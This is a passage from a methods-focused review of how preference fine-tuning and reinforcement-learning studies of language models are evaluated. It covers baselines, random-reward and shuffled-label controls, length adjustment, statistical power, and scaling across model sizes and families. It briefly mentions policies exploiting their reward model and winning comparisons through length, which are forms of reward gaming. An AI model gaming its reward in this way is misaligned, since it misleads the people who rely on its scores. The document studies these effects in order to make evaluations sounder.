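The last column isn't a fair estimate of the true gains, because it takes the "before" score from one test set-up and the "after" score from another. A better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. If it added 15 points to every score, before and after training, the original gains would be right. Testing both checkpoints in the same good set-up would settle this, and Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish their checkpoints and individual answers so that others could run this test. They conceded that it isn't entirely fair to compare a trained model that sees no worked examples with a starting model that sees a few, but argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. Their post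 is good evidence that the papers had not established their claims, but weaker evidence that the methods don't work.

The criticised researchers have since moved closer to this view. The Spurious Rewards team acknowledged in "Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts" that sensitivity to prompts makes baselines hard to compare between papers, but reported that their results held across several prompts. Shao and colleagues wrote in their February 2026 revision that large gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

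Another of the seven papers now includes a baseline that addresses this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single mathematics problem, and its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. They then trained the same model with a reward for any final answer that the marking program could read, right or wrong. Training on the single problem added 8.6 points beyond this format baseline, which is still notable for one example, but better formatting could account for the other 29 of the 37.6 points gained. On one test problem, for example, the untrained model had repeated the word "Highlight" and never given an answer.

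Decoding settings also affect the comparison. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Changing the sampling temperature shifted a model's accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware by up to 8. They recommend choosing the best temperature for each model separately and averaging at least 30 evaluations on tests this small.

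Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under standard conditions. OpenRS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning, scored 29.7%, down from a reported 46.7%, a difference of about five problems. They found no significant improvement over its starting model. DeepScaleR fell from 43.1% to 37.0%, but it and another model, FastCuRL, still beat the same starting model significantly on many tests.

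Failing to find an improvement is less conclusive than confirming one. Suppose training changes accuracy by a different amount on each problem, with an SD of 20 points. With 30 problems, the standard error is $20/\sqrt{30} \approx 3.7$ points, no matter how many answers the model gives to each. At the 1% level that Hochlehnert and colleagues used, a one-sided test would have 90% power only for true gains of about 13 points or more. An evaluation on AIME'24 alone could easily miss a smaller but useful gain.

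For a chat model, the equivalent baseline is the starting model prompted with a short description of the desired style and a few good examples. Adding examples alone to GPT-3's prompt considerably reduced InstructGPT's lead over it. Researchers should choose the baseline's prompt on development data and spend similar effort on prompts for the trained model.

### SFT on the preferred responses

The preferred responses in a comparison dataset are fairly good answers, so a policy might improve simply because it was trained on them. In that case, the rejected responses and the reward model were unnecessary. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred responses alone.

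Training DPO and SFT on the same comparisons equalizes their data but not their compute. Running a response through a model takes roughly one unit of computation, and calculating the updates takes about two more. For each comparison, DPO does both for two responses and also runs each through the reference model, for a total of $2 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = 8$ units. SFT on the preferred response alone takes 3. An SFT baseline with equal compute can therefore make about 2.7 passes over the data for each pass that DPO makes. Extra passes may lead to overfitting, so researchers should use development data to choose the number of passes and treat equal compute as an upper limit.

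PPO also generates new responses during training, so a third version of the baseline can use new responses too. Researchers can sample several responses per prompt from the starting model and fine-tune on the one that the reward model scores highest for each prompt. This gives SFT the reward model's information without any reinforcement learning.

SFT can be a strong baseline. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models trained from Qwen2.5 base models, reinforcement learning usually produced significant gains, but the versions instruction-tuned by Qwen's developers often did about as well or better. SFT on written-out reasoning from larger models also gave consistent gains on new tests. There were exceptions, such as DAPO, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning that clearly beat the instruction-tuned version. These comparisons show that beating a base model is a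 low standard when an instruction-tuned version exists, but they don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the SFT models learned from different data and sometimes from a much stronger teacher model.

Stiennon and colleagues could have added this baseline to their summarisation study without collecting new labels, by fine-tuning on the summaries their labellers preferred.

### Best-of-n with the same reward model

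Comparing the trained policy with best-of-n sampling tests whether training was needed. The reward model selects the best of, say, 16 responses from the starting model, and people compare that response with one from the trained policy. The reward model can't score this comparison, because the best-of-n response was chosen for its high reward. Trying several values of n on development prompts is also sensible, since a larger n isn't always better.

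If the trained policy beats best-of-16, training has found answers that the starting model seldom writes or that the reward model would not have picked out. If the two are equal, training may still be worthwhile, because the policy generates one response per request and best-of-16 generates 16. If training takes as much computation as generating two million responses, the policy makes up for it after about 133,000 requests, since it saves 15 responses on each one, ignoring the computation used for scoring. That is a small number of requests for a popular product, but the claim is then that training saves computation, rather than that it gives better answers than best-of-16.

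### Random rewards and shuffled labels

A random-reward control keeps the prompts, algorithm and number of updates the same but replaces the reward with a coin toss. Because the coin toss contains no information about which answers are good, it should produce no gain on average. But Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. By this measure, the information in the correct rewards added only 7.7 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models they tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the alternatives changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

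The explanation that Shao and colleagues favour is a bias in the algorithm. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{SD}(r)}.$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With random rewards the advantages average zero, so the pushes should cancel. However, GRPO and PPO both limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Let $R$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Once $R$ rises above $1+\epsilon$, a positive advantage no longer has any effect, and once it falls below $1-\epsilon$, a negative one has none. This is called clipping. The average push on the policy is then proportional to

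$$\begin{cases} +\nabla R & \text{if } R < 1-\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le R \le 1+\epsilon,\\ -\nabla R & \text{if } R > 1+\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

The push returns the probability towards the permitted range, but its effect depends on the token's starting probability. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the algorithm pushes down a token that starts at 0.02 once its probability exceeds 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible. The algorithm therefore restrains increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones, so the model does more of what it already tended to do.

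Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points, which is half of the actual gain. The other half must have another source, such as better formatting or less repetition.

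Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect of random rewards to the algorithm. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards under four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient of expected reward more closely, left its performance flat. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. They then used GRPO to train a policy on two options with equal average rewards, and the policy drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start.

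The algorithm can't be the whole explanation, because different models respond differently to the same updates. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of the open OLMo-2 model on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set of responses. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main pretraining and the other from early in the next stage.

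| Source of responses | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of responses. The run with the 80% result gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the mean gain in its row. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. With the later checkpoint's own responses, the average gain was about 11.7 points even without the best run.

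The instructions in the prompt mattered too. When Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem, one of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no recorded score exceeded 23%.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, so contamination can't explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes a third explanation, that clipping mainly makes the model's answers less varied and stronger models gain because random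 rewards do them less damage. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

Researchers can use the random-reward control without settling this dispute. If random rewards produce most of the gain, little of it is due to the real reward, whatever the mechanism. But the control needs several runs, since scores can rise with one seed and fall with another.

For preference fine-tuning, the equivalent is to shuffle the labels. With DPO, this means swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs. Let $z$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how much more the policy favours one response than the reference model does. With coin-toss labels, the expected loss for a pair is

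$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-z),$$

which is lowest at $z=0$, where the policy has no new preference between the two. Shuffled labels therefore give DPO no general direction to learn, although a large model can memorise the labels it happens to see. If its win rate still rises, something other than the preferences is responsible.

A model trained with PPO can be compared with two controls. The first uses a reward model fitted to shuffled labels. Its scores are meaningless but consistent, so the policy can still learn to raise them, perhaps by writing longer answers. The second shuffles a good reward model's scores among responses to the same prompt, which removes that consistency. The second control tests the algorithm alone, while the first also tests biases that the reward model has before it learns anything from people.

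### Length

Longer answers often win comparisons, and preference fine-tuning often makes answers longer, as it did in the summarisation experiments. A model's win rate could therefore rise by several points without its answers becoming more accurate or relevant.

The most direct control is a policy trained with length as its only reward. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained one in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) and found that it reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the SFT model. Their judge was a language model, so either the longer answers were better or the judge rated them higher for their length. In both cases, the learned reward model improved the policy little more than a reward for length did.

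Researchers can also adjust for length after the comparison. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), for a benchmark in which a model judge compares chatbot answers with those of a fixed opponent. In simplified form, they fit

$$\log\frac{P(\text{win})}{1-P(\text{win})} = \theta + \gamma\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\right),$$

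where $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers and $s$ is its SD. The full version also adjusts for the difficulty of each prompt. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. If $\theta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 0.4$ and the tanh term is 0.8 for a typical pair, the raw win rate is about 65% and the adjusted one is 57%. The adjustment raised the benchmark's rank correlation with the human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

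This adjustment can remove part of the real improvement, since a trained model may write more because it now answers the whole question. It can also be unreliable if nearly all of the trained model's answers are longer, because the estimate for equal length then depends on very few pairs of similar length. Evaluators can avoid both problems by prompting the starting model to write answers about as long as the trained model's and having people compare the two. If people still prefer the trained model's answers, length alone can't explain the preference.

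### An established method, tuned as hard

Researchers who propose a new method usually spend weeks finding good settings for it and may run the older method with its defaults. The extra search alone can make the new method score higher. Suppose two methods are equally good and each one's scores vary across settings with an SD of 2 points. On average, the best of 20 settings is 1.87 SDs above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 SDs above. A researcher who tries 20 settings for the new method and three for the old one should therefore expect the new one to lead by about 2 points.

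Some apparent differences between preference methods come from differences in training setup. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues examined several relatives of DPO in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms Are a Blur* (2025). Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, which combine SFT and preference training in a single stage, initially did worse than two-stage methods. With a separate SFT stage and a tuned equivalent of DPO's $\beta$, both performed about as well as DPO.

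Even careful researchers can accidentally weaken a method they are comparing against. When Shao and colleagues applied Wang and colleagues' single-example method to Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting model scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the checkpoint Wang and colleagues had released scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. Shao and colleagues had left out a loss term that encourages varied answers, and they acknowledged that this might explain the gap. They had also used the same training problem for every model, although the best problem may differ between models. Their finding that the method often fails outside the Qwen family would be more secure if they had tuned the method separately for each model.

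Bugs can weaken a baseline just as poor tuning can. According to *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods* (2026), researchers had compared newer methods that mix SFT and reinforcement learning with a standard baseline, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, that software bugs had weakened. The best protection is to reproduce the baseline's published score before making comparisons, or to test the checkpoint its developers released. A baseline that scores well below its published result may have a bug, and beating it is weak evidence until someone finds the cause.

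An equal budget can mean an equal number of settings or equal compute. The two differ when one method's runs use more compute, so a study should report both. It should also list the settings it tried, choose between them on the same development prompts, and retrain the best ones with new seeds. A graph of the best development score after 1, 5, 10 and 20 settings is also useful because it shows whether the older method was still improving when the search stopped.

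### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a chat model with a new preference method, and people prefer its answers to a fixed opponent's on 62% of 2,000 prompts. The starting model wins on 50%, so the developer announces a gain of 12 percentage points.

| Baseline | Win rate against the fixed opponent | New method's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, default prompt | 50.0% | 12.0 points |
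| Starting model, recommended prompt and decoding settings | 54.0% | 8.0 points |
| Same algorithm, random rewards | 55.0% | 7.0 points |
| Same algorithm, reward for length | 57.0% | 5.0 points |
| SFT on the preferred responses, equal compute | 58.0% | 4.0 points |
| Best-of-16 with the same reward model | 59.0% | 3.0 points |
| DPO, tuned as hard as the new method | 60.5% | 1.5 points |

The developer shouldn't add up the baselines' gains, because they overlap. SFT probably teaches some formatting that a good prompt also supplies, and the policy trained for length may benefit from the same algorithmic bias as the one trained on random rewards.

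The last lead is also too small to trust. If the verdicts on the two methods have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the standard error of their difference is about 1.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 3.6. If each method also had only one training run, and scores vary across runs with an SD of one point, the interval widens to about −2 to 5. The developer can still say that this checkpoint beats the starting model by about 8 points when both have good prompts, which may be all that its users care about. To claim that the new method beats DPO, the developer would need more training runs and a direct comparison of the two methods.

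## How many model sizes and model families are needed?

Repeated runs on one starting model can show which of two methods is better for that model, but not whether the same method would win on a model ten times the size or one from another company. Claiming that a method is better across model sizes and families requires results from several of each.

### One size, two sizes or a series

Testing two model sizes can show that a gain is larger in one model than in the other, but not that it follows a trend, because a straight line passes through any two points. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) nevertheless reports a "positive scaling trend" for a way of selecting RLHF prompts, based on tests of one small model and one large one.

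A line has a slope and an intercept, so fitting one to results from three model sizes leaves one degree of freedom for estimating how far the results stray from the line. With one training run per size, this deviation is also the only evidence about noise.

| Sizes | Degrees of freedom | Standard errors either side of the slope in a 95% interval | Chance that scores unrelated to size rise or fall steadily |
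|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | No interval possible | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 8% |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 2% |
| 7 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.04% |

Repeated runs at each size give a separate estimate of the noise. Huang and colleagues' summarisation reproduction used four seeds at each of three sizes, so it can show that larger models did better within that range. But three sizes leave only one degree of freedom for checking that the trend is linear, and any prediction for a larger model depends on that linearity.

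*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained policies with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest, and it also shrank with a larger reward model. The paper concludes that larger policies benefit less from RLHF, but it reports no repeated runs for this comparison. With model size on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the two end values reaches zero at about 2 trillion parameters, but a curve that levels off at 1.5% could fit the three points just as well.

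The size of the gain also depends on whether one measures it in percentage points or as a share of the model's initial errors. A model that improves from 50% to 54.4% corrects 8.8% of its errors, and one that improves from 80% to 81.9% corrects 9.5%. Larger models usually start higher, so their gains can be smaller in points without being smaller as a share of errors.

A trend across three model sizes can reverse from one test to another. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five small models on three collections of text, giving 15 configurations. Three of the models came from the Pythia family, and the table gives their estimated win rates after PPO against their own SFT versions.

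| Text | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 48.6% | 52.8% | 59.9% |
| News articles | 45.7% | 45.6% | 45.9% |
| Wikipedia articles | 48.6% | 50.5% | 39.9% |

A researcher would conclude that PPO helps larger models more if they tested only on the stories, but that it harms the largest if they tested only on the Wikipedia articles. Haque and colleagues computed their confidence intervals from 200 prompts per configuration, not from repeated training runs, so new runs might not reproduce this pattern. The win rates also come from the reward model used in training, so higher rates may not reflect better writing.

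### The OXRL study

The most detailed evidence that model size can change the ranking of methods comes from about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (Li, 2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*). The runs used OXRL, a software framework that runs 51 fine-tuning algorithms with the same data loading, optimiser and evaluation.

The main experiment compared eight algorithms on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with 1,319 test questions. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the training problems, with no human preference labels. SFT used the reference solutions.

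| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

IPO, KTO and SimPO are relatives of DPO, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO. GSPO and CISPO, also versions of GRPO, scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters. Li trained only five of the eight methods at 7 billion. Among those five, SimPO was worst at 1.5 billion and best at 7 billion, while SFT went from first to last. Li calls this a complete inversion and advises developers to test methods at the size they intend to deploy.

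The advice is sensible, but the evidence for SimPO's rise is weak. GSM8K's strict scoring accepts an answer only in a prescribed format, and the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under it. Flexible scoring, which looks for the answer elsewhere in the text, gave the same model 62.9%, so the low strict scores at that size mostly reflect formatting. The three trained 3-billion-parameter models that Li rescored got between 41% and 44% under flexible scoring, about 20 points below the model they started from.

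Scoring also matters at 7 billion parameters. The table uses Li's original runs, so the strict scores at 1.5 billion differ slightly from those above.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 55.6% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
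| SimPO | 43.4% | 43.1% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With flexible scoring, SimPO is last at 1.5 billion parameters and fourth of five at 7 billion, four points behind DPO. Its rise to first place therefore reflects formatting, as Li partly acknowledges. SFT falls from first to last under both kinds of scoring, which is better evidence that model size changes the ranking.

SimPO's settings may also have held it back. Its loss is

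$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

which compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses and asks the preferred one to lead by a margin $\gamma$. With Li's values of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the preferred response reaches the margin only when it leads by 5 nats per token, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable as the rejected response's. That is an extreme target, and other settings might have changed SimPO's rank at any size.

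Li also changed the training method at 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The main runs at smaller sizes updated every weight. Li compared the two methods at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference, but strict scores at that size mainly measure formatting. In the original runs, SFT scored exactly 18.04% and SimPO exactly 6.90% with both LoRA and full training, which would be a surprising coincidence.

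### The seed bug

Li found late in the project that most of the repeated runs were copies. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which decides the order of the training examples, uses a seed of zero by default, and OXRL did not supply another. Fine-tuning from fixed weights involved no other randomness, so runs with different seeds produced identical models. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

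Li corrected the error and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters with three seeds each. The ranking of the five stayed the same, although SimPO's average was almost five points lower than its original score. At 3 billion parameters, Li did two new runs for DPO and one for each of the other methods. Li did not retrain the 7-billion-parameter models, so each method has only one independent result at the size where the ranking changed.

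The corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters have sample SDs of about 0.7 points for DPO and SFT and 2.2 for SimPO. (Li's figures are lower because Li divides by the number of runs instead of one less.) If the larger models vary by similar amounts, the gap between single SimPO and DPO runs has an SD of about 2.3 points. SimPO's strict lead of 2.0 points over DPO could then easily be due to chance, while its lead of 9.4 points over SFT is probably real.

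The bug also casts doubt on Li's second experiment, which trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each at 1.5 billion parameters. Li reports that 12 of the variants ended with byte-identical losses across all five seeds, which is what the bug would produce. Because the evaluation always chose the most probable next token, identical models should also have had identical accuracy. Yet every variant in the results table has an SD of at least 0.6 points. Li does not explain this discrepancy, so it is unclear what the SDs measure. The calculations below use them as reported.

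### Correcting for many comparisons

Li compared each of the other 19 variants with ordinary DPO. If all the methods were equally good, 19 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 62% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 0.62$. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here to $0.05/19 \approx 0.0026$. This keeps the chance of any false difference to at most 5%, even when the tests share data, as these do.

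Without a correction, four variants differed significantly from DPO. ORPO was 4.1 points better (p = 0.013) and DPOP 3.9 points better (p = 0.019), while AlphaPO and SimPO were worse. After the correction, only SimPO still differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points below DPO, so Li's main result was that no variant beat DPO.

That result depends on the choice of correction. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times the permitted rate divided by the number of tests, and counts that one and all smaller ones as findings. With a permitted rate of 10%, the fourth-smallest p-value (0.0204) is just below its threshold of $4 \times 0.10/19 = 0.0211$, so all four differences would count as findings. Bonferroni suits a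 researcher about to announce a winner, but one choosing variants for a larger follow-up study can accept some false leads and would have kept ORPO and DPOP.

The same problem affects the study of small models. Haque and colleagues report three significant improvements among 15 configurations, but the weakest has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equivalent"

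Li recommends ordinary DPO because no variant was significantly better, and mistakenly states that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of 1 point, or 0.8 SDs. With five runs per arm, a t-test has only about 20% power to detect an effect of 0.8 SDs, and about 2% after Bonferroni correction. It has 80% power only for effects of about 2 SDs, or about 3.4 SDs after correction. Given DPO's SD of 2.27 points, those are effects of 4.6 and 7.7 points.

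Detecting a 1-point difference with the correction would take about 150 runs per variant, or 3,000 in total. The original 100 runs took only about 30 GPU-hours, so 3,000 would take about 900 and cost \$2,700 at Li's price of \$3 per GPU-hour, plus the cost of evaluation. Li could also have divided the original 100 runs better. Every comparison involves DPO, so giving DPO 24 runs and each of the other variants four would reduce the standard error of each comparison by about 15% if all variants had equal SDs.

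To show that two methods perform about equally well, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin $m$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tries to reject two hypotheses, each at the 5% level: that the new method is worse by at least $m$, and that it is better by at least $m$. Rejecting both is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-m$ and $m$. Noise widens the interval, so a small study can't pass this test simply by failing to find a difference.

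The table applies the test to four of Li's variants.

| Variant | Lead over DPO, points | 90% interval | Equivalent to DPO only if the margin exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | +0.1 | −2.7 to 2.9 | 2.9 points |
| KTO | +0.7 | −1.9 to 3.3 | 3.3 points |
| ODPO | −1.4 | −4.7 to 1.9 | 4.7 points |
| ORPO | +4.1 | 2.0 to 6.3 | 6.3 points |

Of all 19, Hinge comes closest to equivalence with DPO, but it could still be almost 3 points better or worse. Researchers often claim smaller improvements for new preference losses. If two methods were truly equal and both had DPO's SD, showing with 80% power that they differ by less than 1 point would take about 90 runs of each. Showing that they differ by less than 2 points would take about 22 runs of each.

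The experiment shows that most of these losses, with one setting each, produce broadly similar scores on this task, but it doesn't establish Li's conclusion that the choice of loss is worth only about 1 point. SPPO's training loss diverged to 84, yet its models scored 52.6%, above DPO's average. Strict accuracy on GSM8K may therefore be a poor measure of how well a method learns from preferences.

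### Trends that predicted a larger run

Studies of RL with verifiable rewards have had more success in predicting large models from small ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with GRPO, and repeated each configuration three times. They describe the share of held-out problems a model gets wrong, $L$, by

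$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N},$$

where $C$ is the training compute and $N$ the number of parameters. The slope $k$ measures how quickly errors fall as compute grows. It rises with size and levels off towards $K_{\max}$.

Fitting $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ to the six sizes up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how quickly the 72-billion-parameter model would improve. Fitting two parameters to six slopes leaves four degrees of freedom, and the largest model provides a further test that would not be possible with only three sizes.

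The equation also fitted four sizes of Llama 3, but Llama's 70-billion-parameter model solved only about 50% of the held-out problems, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model. The trend didn't extend to other subjects. Training on mathematics barely improved programming and science scores, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Tan and colleagues used only one algorithm, so their results can't show whether a ranking of methods holds across model sizes.

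Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, addressed rankings by comparing methods on an 8-billion-parameter model as training compute grew. They fitted each method's pass rate on held-out problems with a curve that rises from $R_0$ to a ceiling $A$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

A method achieves half of its total gain by compute $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A method with a lower ceiling can lead early. Suppose two methods start at 20% with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and achieves half of its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads 35% to 30%. The curves cross at 5,000, and by 10,000 the second leads 51% to 47%.

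Khatri and colleagues found such reversals among real methods. They also fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run of their own recipe, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000. This is strong evidence that results can be extrapolated within a run, but a second run might have followed a different curve.

Khatri and colleagues' comparison of loss functions contradicts OXRL's. In their study, GSPO and CISPO clearly beat a widely used alternative at 8 billion parameters, but in OXRL they were the two worst reinforcement learning losses. The difference may come from model size, or from a fault in OXRL's implementation, where CISPO produced invalid KL values and clipped 73–85% of its updates. Khatri and colleagues raised their own performance ceiling from 52% to 61% just by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, so differences in software may explain why a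 ranking changes between studies.

Extrapolation also has a limited range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the curve that has a ceiling with a simpler one that rises with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the existing data almost perfectly on average ($R^2 > 0.99$), so a good fit doesn't show whether a ceiling exists. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute, while those for programming and planning varied more.

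In RLHF, gold reward often peaks and then falls as the policy exploits its reward model, but none of these curves can turn downwards if compute helps at first. A developer who extrapolates early gains could therefore predict an improvement when the policy is about to get worse.

### Model families and starting ability

Whether a method works at all can depend on the model family. In *Mirage or Method?* (ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test several surprising claims about reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in accuracy on MATH-500.

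| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards | +30.2 points | +6.1 points |
| Random rewards | +16.7 points | −5.7 points |
| One selected training example | +24.4 points | −2.2 points |

Correct rewards helped both models, while the other two methods helped only Qwen. Wu and colleagues attribute this to starting ability, which they measure by how often at least one of several sampled answers is correct. On one set of puzzles where both models were already strong and showed no sign of having seen the test, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 26.4 points and Llama's by 8.8. This is good evidence that model family doesn't fully explain the difference in results.

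Starting ability doesn't predict every result, however. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score on a set of logic problems from 1.5% to 10.2%, although Wu and colleagues class it as weak on such problems. The two models also differ in training as well as family, since only Llama had already been trained to follow instructions. Testing models with and without this training from each family would separate these explanations.

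Haque and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about PPO in small models. They propose that PPO helps when the SFT model's perplexity is below 20, whatever its number of parameters. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means the model predicts the text better.) All five of their reward gains above 0.2 came from models below that threshold. But four of the five were on the children's stories, and PPO raised no model's reward on news articles, even though three of the models tested on them were below the threshold. The kind of text could therefore explain the pattern as well as perplexity does.

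Rankings of training methods sometimes hold across model families. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) compares GRPO, DPO and SFT on questions about cause and effect, and reports that GRPO's advantage extended to Mistral and Llama models and to a 32-billion-parameter model.

If a method works in two model families, that is encouraging but weak evidence that it will work in others. If the two families were a random sample, the method could still fail in up to 78% of families (at 95% confidence). Real families aren't a random sample, since developers copy each other's data and methods, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Researchers who can test only two families should choose ones that differ in starting ability on the task.

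### When small models can stand in for large ones

Small models are good for finding bugs and ruling out settings that make training unstable, but some faults appear only at certain sizes. Haque and colleagues found that 16-bit arithmetic could make PPO's probability ratios exceed a million in models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Without their fix, a graph of results by size would have shown small models failing because of the arithmetic rather than limits on what they can learn.

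A ranking from small models is safer to rely on if the leading method is ahead by many standard deviations across runs, the lead is steady over four or more sizes, and the small models can already do the task. Each size also needs its own hyperparameter tuning. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) studied whether pretraining datasets rank in the same order on small models as on larger ones, and found that the small model's learning rate was the main factor in whether the rankings matched. Although this result is for pretraining, a poorly chosen learning rate could also distort a comparison of preference fine-tuning methods.

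If two methods are close, the developer should compare them at the intended size. Showing that a lead *changes* with size takes even more runs, because the change is a difference between two differences. With $R$ runs of each method at each of two sizes, its variance is $4\sigma^2/R$, which doubles the number of runs required:

$$R \approx 42\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

To detect a two-SD change in one method's lead over another between two model sizes with 90% power, a study needs about 11 runs of each method at each size, or 44 in total.

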